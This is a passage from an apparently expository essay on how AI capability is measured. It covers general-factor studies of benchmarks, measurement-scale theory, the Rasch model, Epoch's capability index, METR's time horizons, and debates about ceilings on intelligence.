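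The story is plausible, but each period includes only three to eight models. Four models can differ in at most three independent ways, so even random scores on four tests would give a first component that explains roughly 60% of the variance on average. The 64% in the last period is therefore hardly distinguishable from chance. Krakauer calls the result for that period descriptive, and in the appendix, a second component never passes a test against randomly shuffled scores.

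A comparison of the two middle periods, with seven models in each, is somewhat stronger evidence. On five benchmarks, the first component fell from 92% in the earlier period to 77% in the later one. Krakauer argues that time can't explain this drop, because the models in each period are only months apart. But the earlier period lasted thirteen months and the later one six, and scores on the five benchmarks were rising by 9 to 34 points a year. The longer period contains more of this general rise, so its first component should be larger even if the relationship between the models' abilities stayed the same.

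Krakauer also reports that most of the remaining correlations are negative when the first component is removed, and concludes that gains in one ability come at the expense of another. Some of this negative correlation is a mathematical result of removing the component. The first component gives the five benchmarks nearly equal weight, so what remains of each model's five scores has to add up to almost zero. Five quantities that add up to zero have an average correlation of about −0.25, and Krakauer's average was −0.24. The differences between pairs of benchmarks may still be meaningful. Competition mathematics and graduate-level science stayed positively correlated (0.59), while school arithmetic and graduate-level science correlated at −0.80. The sample was only 19 models, so these differences would need to be tested in a larger study.

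### How many dimensions there are

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* examines what one general factor leaves unexplained in a larger collection of benchmarks. The first principal component captured about half the variance and gave every benchmark a positive weight. The second, which was only borderline significant, contrasted agentic tasks, in which a model operates a computer or does office work over many steps, with visual tests and advanced mathematics. The five models that scored highest on it were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, hence the title. Epoch AI links this to Anthropic's deliberate focus on agentic coding, and suggests that the models of that time did not become exceptional at mathematics because it had not received a similar investment.

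Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) found similar differences when they placed 179 models and 38 benchmarks on a single scale in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. They acknowledge that a single number can't fully capture what a model can do, but it predicted scores fairly well, accounting for 71% of the variation on average in benchmarks with more than 25 results. The exceptions followed a pattern, with several Claude models doing better than predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that combines images with text, and some of Google's Gemini models doing the reverse.

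Other researchers have counted more dimensions. *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (Burnell, Hao and colleagues, 2023) found three factors in the scores of 29 models on 27 tasks. *From Benchmarks to Skills* (Maimon, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) found eight with 60 models and 44 tasks. The count depends partly on the tests and models chosen, and partly on the rule for how many factors to keep. Maimon and colleagues kept enough factors to explain 85% of the variance, while Zhu kept only those larger than random data would produce, which left one.

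The extra dimensions can matter even when they are small. Maimon and colleagues describe two models with almost the same rating (1322 and 1316) on a site where users vote for the better of two answers, but quite different strengths across the eight factors. Zhu hid one benchmark at a time and tried to predict its scores from the others. Three factors did better than one at predicting the economic benchmarks, which imitate paid professional work, although the standard criteria had supported only one factor. The gain was small, about 4% of the variance, and it reversed with a different family of prediction methods.

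Creativity may be another partly separate dimension. *AGC-Bench* (2026) reports that a single factor explains 81.5% of the variance in 83 models' scores across six kinds of creative task. Statistically removing a measure of fluid reasoning, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems, lowered the figure only to 76.8%. Creativity is therefore more than fluid reasoning, at least as these tests measure the two. But larger and newer models could still do better on all six kinds of task for the same reasons they do better on other tasks.

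### How to find out whether there is one cause

Epoch AI contrasts two possible worlds. In a "deep" world, one ability governs how well a model does on seemingly unrelated tasks, so improving it improves them all. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, and developers invest in each one separately because customers want them all. Benchmark scores look nearly the same in both worlds. AI history has examples of each. AlphaGo was superhuman at the board game Go but could do nothing else, while early language models, trained only to predict the next piece of text, beat specialised systems at one language task after another.

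A better comparison would start with models of the same date, size and compute whose developers had different priorities. If the correlation between skills is only contingent, a model that was ahead in coding would be no more likely than its rivals to be ahead in law, and the first component would shrink towards the level expected for unrelated skills. If the component stayed large, date and compute couldn't explain it, but overlapping data and work towards known tests still could. The comparison therefore also needs tests that developers have never seen, preferably of an unusual kind. Epoch AI proposes such a test but points out that outsiders don't know what a model saw in training, so they can't tell what would be unusual for it.

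An experiment would give more direct evidence. Raising one ability alone would distinguish the theories of human g, but researchers cannot make identical copies of a person to compare. A developer can copy a model exactly, train one copy on coding and the other on an equal amount of assorted text, and then test both on law, chemistry, chess and negotiation. If the coding training raised all the scores by about as much as the factor loadings imply, the premise that capability is one quantity would have real support. If it raised only coding and a few related skills, the general factor would mostly reflect how developers had spent their money.

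### Why the same data look so different

People draw opposite conclusions from the same scores. Oldenburg, Dhar and Søgaard (2025), in *Realist and Pluralist Conceptions of Intelligence and Their Implications on AI Research*, trace this to assumptions that researchers seldom state. Realists think of intelligence as one universal capacity that every intelligent system has to some degree, while pluralists think of it as many capacities, each suited to particular surroundings, with no common measure.

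Haznitrama and colleagues found that one factor explains 75% of the variance in models' benchmark scores. A realist would see this as a direct measurement of a common capacity. Ilić and Gignac lean towards this view, suggesting that models may share an underlying efficiency in processing information, though they leave open whether the scores reflect intelligence or only acquired expertise. A pluralist is more likely to conclude that the benchmarks are too alike, and Haznitrama and colleagues interpret their result as a sign that many benchmarks measure the same thing. They then gave ten models three tests adapted from neuropsychology. Scores on one of these, a set of picture puzzles, were almost unrelated to the models' average on standard benchmarks (a correlation of 0.09).

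The two camps also interpret failures differently. When Sébastien Bubeck and colleagues tested OpenAI's GPT-4 in 2023, they saw an early, incomplete general intelligence, and treated its weakness at planning as a missing component that further work could supply. A pluralist takes such a failure as a sign that the model works differently from a person and that there may be no such component to add. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell has long objected to calling each narrow success a first step towards general intelligence. She has quoted an engineer who compared this to claiming that a monkey climbing a tree was making progress towards landing on the moon.

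Realists and pluralists can each explain almost any factor study. A realist can attribute a second dimension to an engineering gap, and a pluralist can attribute a large first dimension to badly chosen tests. The strongest form of pluralism, which Oldenburg and colleagues describe as rejecting comparison between systems altogether, fits badly with the evidence on AI models, because a model's scores on some tests predict its scores on others. It fits the evidence from comparisons between models and people rather better.

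Whether people are realists or pluralists also affects what they fear. Oldenburg and colleagues find that realists worry most about a superintelligence that surpasses people in every field, while pluralists worry most about separate harms in separate fields, such as biased decisions in criminal justice. A pluralist could still worry about a machine with several separate superhuman abilities, so the philosophical position doesn't settle whether AI is dangerous.

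### The problem of weights

Chilson and Schwitzgebel would still object even if the factor studies were much better. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* defines general intelligence as the ability to use information to achieve many kinds of goal in many kinds of environment. To turn that into one number, someone has to list the kinds of goal and environment and weight each one. There are countless ways to do this, and Chilson and Schwitzgebel see no neutral way to choose. Whatever score one reasonable scheme gives a system, another equally reasonable one will give a very different score.

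In 2007, the computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed a formula that makes the difficulty visible:

Υ(π) = Σ w(μ) × V(π, μ)

Here π is the system, μ an environment, V how well the system does in that environment, and w the environment's weight. Legg and Hutter give simpler environments more weight. But an environment's simplicity depends on the language used to describe it, so a different language gives different weights.

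How much the weights matter depends on the correlations. Divide Ilić and Gignac's 12 tests into two sets of six and use the average of each set as a rival measure of general ability. With a typical correlation of 0.73 between tests, the two measures should correlate at

(6 × 0.73) / (1 + 5 × 0.73) = 0.94

although they have no test in common. Almost any weighting of such tests would put those 591 models in nearly the same order. If the typical correlation were 0.2, as it might be among close rivals of the same date and size, the figure would be 0.60, and the choice of tests would often decide which model came out ahead. Chilson and Schwitzgebel accept part of this, since they write that a single scale loses a great deal of information to the extent that correlations are weak.

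Their objection is stronger when AI is compared with people, which is the comparison that matters for superhuman AI. They call AI "strange intelligence" because it combines superhuman abilities with mistakes that few people would make, and a scale that works well for comparing models may not work for comparing them with people. Haznitrama and colleagues give examples from ten models released in 2025. People solved about 81% of the picture puzzles but only about 44% of a version in symbols and text, while the models generally did better with text. In a game of finding tokens hidden in boxes, people mainly struggled to remember which boxes they had opened. With a full record of past moves they were almost perfect, but several models with the same record scored near zero on the hardest picture version. Only 11 people played the game and nine took the text puzzles, so the exact figures are rough,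 but it is clear enough that people and models have different kinds of strengths and weaknesses. A scale could therefore put a model above people if it weighted text heavily and below them if it weighted pictures heavily.

### Larger than a human

*Does It Matter That Intelligence Isn't One-Dimensional?*, a blog post, gives a well-known reply to these arguments, taken from the satirical paper *On the Impossibility of Supersized Machines*. The paper argues that no machine could be larger than a human, because size might mean height, weight or volume, people differ on all three, and no one has agreed on a single measure of largeness. The argument fails because a cargo ship is obviously larger than a person.

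The reply works for the ship because the ship is taller, heavier and more voluminous, so it is ahead under any weighting, like Good's ultraintelligent machine. A fishing rod is a harder case because it can be twice as long as a child is tall and still weigh far less. AI systems can also be hard to rank. If one scores 9 on coding and 4 on vision, and another scores 6 and 5, the first is ahead when coding counts for more than a quarter of the total and behind when it counts for less.

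A current AI model does better than one from 2019 on practically any test, so it is safe to call it more capable. The comparison is less clear for Claude and Gemini, because Ho and colleagues found that each did better on some tests. The blog post defines artificial general intelligence as the point at which nobody can find anything that AI does worse than a human. That definition makes the comparison between AI and humans sound, but it applies only once humans have lost their lead on every task.

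The post concedes that adult humans aren't smarter than chimpanzees in literally every way, but replies, much as Bostrom did with gorillas, that chimpanzees survive only because people let them. This is a good argument about danger, but it now depends on a few abilities having very large effects, whatever happens on the other dimensions, and no longer on the analogy with size. The philosopher Kenny Easwaran, who helped develop the post's argument, disagreed with part of it. Easwaran expects AI systems to keep doing some things that are foolish and bad for them, however skilled they become. They may learn to avoid their weak spots, as people turn on the light in a dark room, but a system with a very big plan will run into some of them anyway. Easwaran thinks this makes the risk stranger but doesn't remove it.

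Even a system that leads on every dimension doesn't lead by a definite amount overall. A statue with a person's proportions and ten times the height has a hundred times the surface area and a thousand times the volume. It is larger than the person on all three measures, but how many times larger depends on which measure is used.

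## What kind of number a capability score is

Even when everyone agrees on one measure, a system that scores 60 doesn't necessarily have twice the ability of one that scores 30. In 1946 the psychologist S. S. Stevens sorted scales into types by how much arithmetic their numbers support. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Models*, a textbook chapter on measuring AI, applies these types to benchmark scores.

On an ordinal scale, only the order of the numbers means anything. Leaderboard ranks, for example, show which of two models is better but not by how much. On an interval scale, differences also have meaning. The step from 10°C to 20°C is as large as the one from 20°C to 30°C, but 20°C isn't twice as hot as 10°C, because the zero is set by convention. A ratio scale, such as length or mass, has a true zero, so one rod can be twice as long as another.

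An ordinal scale can't be used to project a trend. If all we know is that each of three models is better than the last, we can number them 1, 2 and 3, but 1, 10 and 100 or 1, 1.5 and 1.75 would be just as correct. The first series rises steadily, the second accelerates and the third levels off.

The same number can belong to different types of scale, depending on its use. A benchmark score of 86% means twice as many correct answers as a score of 43%, but as a measure of the ability behind those answers, the score may be only ordinal.

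### Why an IQ of 10,000 has no meaning

IQ scores come from ranks. Test makers give a test to a large sample of people, rank the results, and assign IQs so that the scores follow a bell curve with an average of 100 and, on most tests, a standard deviation of 15. An IQ of 130 means someone did better than about 98% of the population.

The top rank among eight billion people, about 6.33 standard deviations above average, therefore corresponds to an IQ of

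100 + 6.33 × 15 ≈ 195

An IQ of 10,000 would be (10,000 − 100) / 15 = 660 standard deviations above average. About one person in 10^94,592 would score that high, and the observable universe has only about 10^80 atoms. The score makes no more sense under an older definition of IQ, which divided a child's mental age by their actual age and multiplied by 100. A ten-year-old with an IQ of 10,000 would perform like an average 1,000-year-old.

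Chollet is therefore right to object to the number, but his objection doesn't rule out machines that go far beyond people. A machine slightly better than the best person and one vastly better would both rank first, so their IQ scores would be the same. To measure distances beyond the human range, we need a scale that doesn't depend on ranking people.

### Michell's objection and the Rasch model

The psychologist Joel Michell raises a more basic problem. Whether an ability is a quantity at all is a factual question, and Michell argues that psychologists started measuring abilities without testing their assumption that it is. We can test whether length is a quantity by laying two rods end to end and checking that their lengths add up, but we can't combine two people's abilities in this way.

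Defenders of mental measurement often reply with a formula that the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch published in 1960. It is the simplest of the item response models, which Columbia University's *Item Response Theory* describes as linking an unobservable trait to people's observed answers. In Rasch's version,

P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − b))

where θ is the ability of the person or AI system and b is the difficulty of the task. When the two are equal, the chance of success is 50%. The odds of success, meaning the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, are e^(θ − b). If one model's ability is 1 unit above another's, its odds are therefore about 2.7 times as high on every task, easy or hard. The unit keeps the same meaning all along the scale, as an interval scale requires. Elo ratings use essentially the same formula, with an opponent's strength in place of the task's difficulty.

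The formula may of course be wrong. Conjoint measurement, a theory that Duncan Luce and John Tukey published in 1964, provides ways to find out. If success depends only on ability minus difficulty, models must come in the same order on every task. There is also a condition on the distances between them. Take models A, B and C, and three tasks of increasing difficulty:

1. A does at least as well on task 2 as B does on task 1, so A's lead over B makes up for the extra difficulty of task 2.
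2. B does at least as well on task 3 as C does on task 2, so B's lead over C makes up for the extra difficulty of task 3.
3. A's lead over C must then make up for both steps, so A must do at least as well on task 3 as C does on task 1.

If the third statement is false while the first two are true, no set of abilities and difficulties can reproduce the results.

Psychologists can rarely run this test on people, because someone who is asked the same question a hundred times will remember it. A language model can answer each time without remembering earlier attempts, so researchers can directly measure its chance of success on each question. Stanford AIMS Lab points out that this lets researchers test in AI an assumption that psychologists have had to make about people.

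Michell also objects to the Rasch model in particular. If people performed with perfect consistency, each would pass every task below their ability and fail every task above it, and the results would reveal only an order. The distances between abilities come entirely from people's inconsistency. Asking an AI model the same questions repeatedly doesn't remove this worry, because a developer can make its answers more or less random by changing one setting. That could change the estimated distances even though the model had learned nothing.

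Passing the test wouldn't be conclusive, either. Researchers can make almost any data pass by deleting enough questions. A benchmark might also pass because it measures one quantity very well, namely how many of the questions the model memorized in training.

When the comparison includes people, some well-known benchmarks fail the condition about order. According to *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index*, most people are nearly perfect on abstract visual puzzles and close to chance on graduate-level science questions, while many models show the opposite pattern.

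### How an ability score can grow forever

The Epoch Capabilities Index is a prominent attempt to put AI models on one open-ended scale. It uses the formula that Ho and colleagues developed:

score = 1 / (1 + e^−α(C − D))

Here C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is how steeply scores rise with capability. A computer program finds the values that best fit all the known scores.

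The index combines many benchmarks because each is informative only over a limited range. *A benchmark is a sensor* describes the trade-off in writing a benchmark of 1,000 questions. If the questions are about equally hard, they distinguish models finely within a narrow range, but if their difficulty varies widely, they cover a wider range with few questions at each level. Epoch AI has combined 41 benchmarks in the index, using models that took several of them to work out the benchmarks' relative difficulty.

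The formula also shows how an unbounded ability can produce a bounded success rate. On a benchmark with α = 1 and D = 0, models with capabilities of 0, 5, 10 and 15 would score 50%, 99.3%, 99.995% and 99.99997%. Capability rises by the same amount each time, but the later scores barely change because almost no failures remain. A harder benchmark could produce clearly different scores for the later models.

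Epoch AI notes that the index has no maximum. This is a property of the formula and is not evidence of how far real systems can go. The same formula would fit an ability with a physical limit, and the scores would stop rising at some point on the scale.

The zero and the unit are also arbitrary, so the ratio of two scores is meaningless. Epoch AI set Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, which makes GPT-5's score 1.15 times as high. On the scale Ho and colleagues used, it was 1.3 to 1.5 times as high, depending on the version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

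An index value doesn't correspond to any one success rate either. Epoch AI's *Interpreting ECI* puts one version of GPT-5 mini at about 142. That model got 78% on a test of competition mathematics and 19% on FrontierMath, a much harder benchmark.

Differences between scores are more likely to be meaningful. Epoch AI describes the scale as linear, so that in theory a rise from 100 to 110 is as impressive as one from 140 to 150. That would make it an interval scale. But α varies between benchmarks, so a one-unit gain multiplies the odds of success by more on some benchmarks than on others. Stanford AIMS Lab argues that a scale like this has equal intervals only because its makers assumed a particular curve. The scale can still be very useful for ranking models and for predicting their scores within the range of the data.

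The assumption matters when people measure whether progress is speeding up. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, estimated in November 2026 that scores on AECI, a benchmark index for Anthropic's models, had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reports that METR was unsure of the cause. The estimate compares steps low on the scale with steps higher up, so steady progress would produce the same result if the higher steps were 1.9 times easier to gain. METR had other evidence, but its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative, so outsiders can't judge how well that evidence supports the estimate.

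### The same progress on three scales

Suppose that three successive models attempt the same set of equally difficult tasks and succeed 50%, 90% and 99% of the time.

| | First model | Second model | Third model | Gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 50% | 90% | 99% | 40 and 9 points |
| Log-odds | 0 | 2.2 | 4.6 | 2.2 and 2.4 |
| Odds | 1 | 9 | 99 | 8 and 90 |

Log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds, and in the Rasch model they equal ability minus difficulty. Progress has nearly stopped when measured by success rate, is almost steady in log-odds, and is accelerating sharply in odds. Someone could therefore cite the success rates in the first row to argue that AI will level off, or the odds in the last row to argue that it will explode.

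Which row matters depends partly on the use. A customer who needs one task done gains 40 points from the second model and only 9 from the third. But the third model is the bigger improvement for a customer whose job consists of ten such tasks in a row, where a single failure ruins the job. If failures are independent, the three models complete about 0.1%, 35% and 90% of these jobs.

The last two rows can also lead to the same forecast, even though one shows steady growth and the other exponential growth. If the log-odds rise by another 2.4, the odds multiply by 11 again, and the fourth model succeeds 99.9% of the time. Adding another 9 points to the success rate instead would give an impossible 108%.

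Even the nearly equal steps in log-odds depend on the choice of curve. Some item response models use the S-shaped curve of the normal distribution, which looks much like Rasch's. The normal curve puts the three models at 0, 1.28 and 2.33, so the second gain is smaller than the first and progress seems to be slowing.

A second task could help decide between the curves. Suppose the first model succeeds 50% of the time on a hard task and 90% on an easy one, while the second model succeeds 90% of the time on the hard task. If success depends on ability minus difficulty, Rasch's curve predicts that the second model will succeed on the easy task 98.8% of the time, and the normal curve predicts 99.5%. Telling these predictions apart would take a few thousand attempts, which is practical with an AI model but not with a person.

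Until someone has justified a scale in some such way, "saturating" and "exponential" describe a set of numbers and not the trait behind them.

### METR's time horizon

METR's time horizon measure may avoid some of these problems because its unit has a meaning outside the test. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured in human working time, that it can complete at a given success rate. Time has a true zero, and two hours are twice as long as one, so time horizon could be a ratio scale.

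As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, METR pays skilled professionals to do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity as fast as they can. The geometric mean of their successful times gives the length of each task. For some tasks METR has no reliable times and relies on estimates. AI agents then attempt the same tasks several times each, and METR fits a curve to each model's results:

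P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^−β(ln h − ln t))

Here t is the length of the task, h is the 50% time horizon, and β is how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. This is another item response model, with the logarithm of human time in place of difficulty. The 80% horizon is

h × (1/4)^(1/β)

In March 2026, METR estimated a 50% horizon of about 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. With β = 0.6, the formula converts a 12-hour horizon at 50% to 1.2 hours at 80% and 20 seconds at 99%. METR doesn't report 99% horizons because it would need many more short tasks to measure them accurately.

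A model's 50% horizon is the task length at which it succeeds about half the time on average, but its chances on individual tasks of that length vary widely. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. Task length is the time a person needs, not the time the model works, and AI agents are typically several times faster than people at the tasks they complete.

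METR released its latest results on November 20, 2026. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of the tasks they can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months. At that rate, it would grow tenfold in a year, to about ten working weeks.

Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR also tested models on work that is harder to score. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A week-long time horizon on tasks with checkable answers therefore doesn't carry over to work that requires judgment. METR had already warned that horizons for different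 kinds of economically valuable work probably vary by several orders of magnitude.

The gap may be very wide even within AI companies. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared horizons estimated from Epoch's index with data on real work inside OpenAI and Google. At 80% success, the estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times Google's. The exact ratios are uncertain, because Naam inferred the benchmark horizons from index scores instead of measuring them. But a gap that large would be a serious problem for forecasting research from benchmark horizons.

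### Whether twice the horizon is twice the ability

The time horizon is a ratio scale for task length. If one model's horizon is four hours and another's is two, the first can handle tasks twice as long, at least on METR's set of tasks, but it doesn't necessarily have twice the ability.

METR's curve assumes that each doubling of the time a task takes a human adds the same amount of difficulty for an AI. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) drops this assumption and estimates how difficulty rises with time from the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks. Difficulty hardly rises between about 2 and 30 minutes, so going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold gains. A model's horizon could grow quickly from 3 to 30 minutes with little improvement in ability.

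Outside that range the relation is close to a straight line, so the logarithm of the horizon may be a reasonable ability scale there. This fits Ho and colleagues' finding that the logarithm of the horizon rises roughly in line with their capability score (R² = 0.85). They estimate that the capability of the best models rose by 0.55 units a year, which corresponds to the horizon growing about 7.6-fold a year.

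The trend is also more robust than the individual horizons. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. If METR had overestimated every task's length by the same factor, all the horizons would be too long, but the doubling time would be unchanged. An error that grows with task length could change the doubling time. One likely source of such an error, which ErnestScribbler couldn't check for, is that METR may have had stronger people attempt the harder tasks.

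The choice of tasks matters more. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports that changing the set of tasks in January 2026 cut the estimated doubling time since 2023 from 165 days to 131. The models were the same, but the new tasks made their progress look faster.

### When the tasks run out

A model's time horizon is easy to estimate when the model succeeds at most short tasks and fails at most long ones. It becomes harder to estimate as models improve, because they fail fewer of the available tasks. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) describes a set of about 230 tasks, none longer than 30 hours. According to *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, only 19 of the software tasks were estimated to take more than 8 hours, and Claude Opus 4.6 solved 14 of those at least some of the time. The 95% confidence interval for its horizon ran from 5.3 to 66 hours.

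With so few failures on the longest tasks, the estimate depends heavily on results from shorter ones. METR changed Claude Opus 4.6's results so that it succeeded at every task shorter than 15 minutes. These results are strictly better than the real ones, yet the estimated 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. Removing the occasional failures on easy tasks made METR's fitted curve steeper, so it fell to 50% at a shorter task length. The same change nearly doubled the 80% horizon, to more than 2 hours.

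A few tasks can have a similar effect. When METR left out the publicly available tasks, Claude Opus 4.6's horizon dropped by 40%, from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes, mostly because of a few machine learning tasks on which it did unusually well. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained the model on them.

The lengths of the longest tasks are also the least certain. METR found that 80% of its estimates were within a factor of four of the true length. The longest estimates are more likely to be too high, just as the highest scorers on an exam are more likely to have been lucky. METR thought correcting for this might lower the leading models' 50% horizons by about 30%, but couldn't rule out any reduction from 0% to 60%.

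By May 2026, METR was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks. The November update added much longer tasks, but Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report that the abilities models need for AI research are becoming more difficult to measure as they quickly improve.

Longer tasks also make the unit less clear. METR counts only work that can't easily be split into independent parts, so a thousand one-hour mathematics problems don't make a thousand-hour task. But teams usually do the work that takes months or years, and their members spend part of that time waiting for results or for one another. It isn't obvious what a three-year horizon would mean for a system that works alone and much faster.

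METR's exponential trend is also weak evidence about whether horizons have a ceiling, or how far away it might be. METR found that an exponential fits the horizons of models released from 2019 to early 2025 much better than a straight line does, and it rejected an S-shaped curve because growth showed no sign of slowing. But the early part of an S-shaped curve looks exponential too, and METR notes that when only that part has been observed, tiny differences in the data can produce wildly different estimates of where the curve will level off.

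## Where abilities reach a ceiling

Even when a curve doesn't show where it will level off, the task sometimes does. A perfect player of noughts and crosses never loses, and no further intelligence can improve on that. For most of the abilities in risk arguments, nobody knows what the best possible performance would be. People who say that an ability has reached a ceiling can mean any of four things:

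1. The test has a maximum score. A system that answers every question correctly gets 100%, whatever else it could do.
2. The task has a perfect solution. Computer scientists proved in 2007 that draughts ends in a draw if neither side makes a mistake, so a program that plays perfectly can't get better at draughts.
3. Part of the outcome is unpredictable. Nobody can expect to call a fair coin correctly more than half the time.
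4. More ability makes little difference to the result. If 2% of a research project consists of waiting for experiments, a researcher who did everything else a thousand times faster would finish 48 times sooner. One who did it a million times faster would finish 50 times sooner.

A curve can flatten because of any of these limits, or only because of the choice of scale, and its shape doesn't show which. A harder test removes only the first limit. Perfect play rules out further improvement only in that game. A researcher whose progress is slowed by waiting for experiments may still be getting smarter.

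### The best possible forecast

Forecasters often measure accuracy with the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the probability they gave and the outcome. The outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, and a lower score is better. Someone who gives an event a 70% chance scores 0.09 if it happens and 0.49 if it doesn't. If the true probability is 0.7, the score to expect is

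0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21

For any true probability p and forecast f,

expected score = p(1 − p) + (f − p)²

Suppose an event has a 70% chance of happening. A forecaster's expected Brier score, where lower is better, is 0.21 from the event's own uncertainty plus the square of the forecaster's error. A forecast of 80% adds 0.01, for an expected score of 0.22. A forecaster who corrects it to 70% gets 0.21, and nobody can do better on average. Someone who knows nothing and says 50% gets 0.25, which is only 0.04 worse than the best possible score.

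The lowest Brier score a forecaster can expect depends on the information available. For events that look 70% likely, the best expected score is 0.21, however well the forecaster reasons. Suppose a new poll splits those events into two equal groups, one with a 90% chance and the other with a 50% chance. The best expected scores are then 0.09 and 0.25, which average 0.17. A machine that reads far more than any person can might therefore be able to reach a lower score than people can.

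For real events, nobody knows the true probabilities, so nobody knows the lowest score a forecaster could expect. Good Judgment's *Superforecasters Outscored Polymarket on the 2026 Senate Races* (2026) compares the company's own forecasts with betting-market prices on the day before the election. The race in Alaska was still undecided. If the Democrat won it, the forecasters' average score over 16 races would be 0.086 and the market's 0.101. If the Republican won, the scores would be 0.108 and 0.130. That one result could change the forecasters' average by 0.022, more than the 0.015 gap between them and the market if the Democrat won. Sixteen races are therefore too few to show how close either came to the best possible forecast.

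### Chollet's optimum

Chollet's case for a ceiling near the human level depends on his definition of intelligence. *On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) proposes a definition for comparing AI systems with each other and with people, which ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Series* summarizes as "skill-acquisition efficiency on unknown tasks". By this definition, a system that learns a new game in ten attempts is more intelligent than one that needs ten thousand, even if they end up playing equally well. Intelligence converts experience into skill, and Chollet's 2026 post compares increasing it to "making the ball rounder", which leaves little room for improvement once the ball is nearly round.

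Coin tosses give an exact example of such an optimum. Take a supply of biased coins whose chances of heads are spread evenly between 0 and 1. After M heads and N tails, the best estimate of a coin's chance of heads is

(M + 1) / (M + N + 2)

Laplace's rule of succession estimates the chance that a coin will land heads as (heads + 1)/(tosses + 2), so after four heads and no tails it gives 5/6 for the next toss. If all possible biases of the coin are equally likely beforehand, the average squared error of this estimate after n tosses is 1/(6(n + 2)). No learner, however intelligent, can achieve a lower average error from the same tosses.

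Chollet's limit applies to how efficiently a learner turns experience into skill, so a learner at that limit can still become more skilled with more experience. The average squared error is 0.0016 after 100 tosses and about a hundredth of that after 10,000. Even if people learn with close to optimal efficiency, a machine that learned no more efficiently from a hundred times as much experience could be much better at the task.

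According to Towell, Chollet answers that people can get most of a machine's advantages in speed and memory from external tools. Towell replies that a notebook can store 500 variables, but its owner can still think about only seven or so at once, and so would miss a pattern that involves all 500 together. Towell's example is AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins, which depend on thousands of interacting parts. AlphaFold is a good example of headroom in skill, but it provides little evidence about efficiency, because it learned from well over 100,000 protein structures that people had already worked out.

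There is little evidence that people are close to the optimum. Towell counts it in Chollet's favour that people score about 85% on the ARC puzzles after seeing very few examples. An AI system passed that mark in 2024, though it used so much computing power that Chollet can reasonably deny it was as efficient as people. But puzzle scores don't show how close people are to the best possible learner. We can calculate what the best learner would do for coins. The general equivalent is Solomonoff induction, which considers every pattern a computer program could generate and favours the simpler ones. No real computer can carry it out, and nobody has measured how far people fall short of it.

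### Yudkowsky's answer to the earlier essay

Chollet had made a broader argument in his 2017 essay *The impossibility of intelligence explosion*. Yudkowsky replied the same year in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion*.

Chollet cited the "no free lunch" theorem, which states that no problem-solving method beats chance across all possible problems, and concluded that there is no such thing as general intelligence. Yudkowsky objected that "all possible problems" includes every world without any patterns, and we don't live in one. If a coin alternates between heads and tails, Laplace's rule will keep giving heads a chance of about 50%, while a person soon notices the pattern and predicts nearly every toss. The rule does poorly here even though no method beats it on ordinary biased coins. A mind could likewise be at its optimum on one range of problems and far from it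 on a wider one.

Towell uses the same theorem to argue against Chollet's optimum, saying that people are near it only for the kinds of problems their ancestors faced. Yudkowsky's objection applies here as well. The theorem guarantees that people do badly on some problems, but those could all be ones that never come up. Protein folding is better evidence, because it did come up and people were stuck on it for decades.

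Chollet also argued that if intelligence brought great power, the most intelligent people would already have taken over the world. Yudkowsky answered that people are too alike for this to show much. In *My Childhood Role Model* (2008), he had drawn a scale that put the village idiot and Einstein almost next to each other, with the chimpanzee far below. The drawing assumes that intelligence lies on a single scale, which is the point in dispute, and nobody measured its distances. His example from the board game Go doesn't depend on that scale, and it shows that the best human play was far from the best possible play. In 2017 AlphaGo Zero started with only the rules, played against itself for three days, and surpassed everything people had learned about the game over many centuries.

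That shows human limits aren't always the limits of the task. It doesn't show how far a machine could surpass people in, for example, diplomacy, where it can't play millions of practice games against itself with a clear winner each time.

Yudkowsky accepts that intelligence has physical limits but calls it a fallacy to infer that bounded intelligence is harmless. His example is a supernova, which isn't infinitely hot, though a fireproof suit wouldn't protect anyone from it. He also allows for diminishing returns, writing that if AI researchers could think a thousand times faster, progress might be only 50 times as fast.

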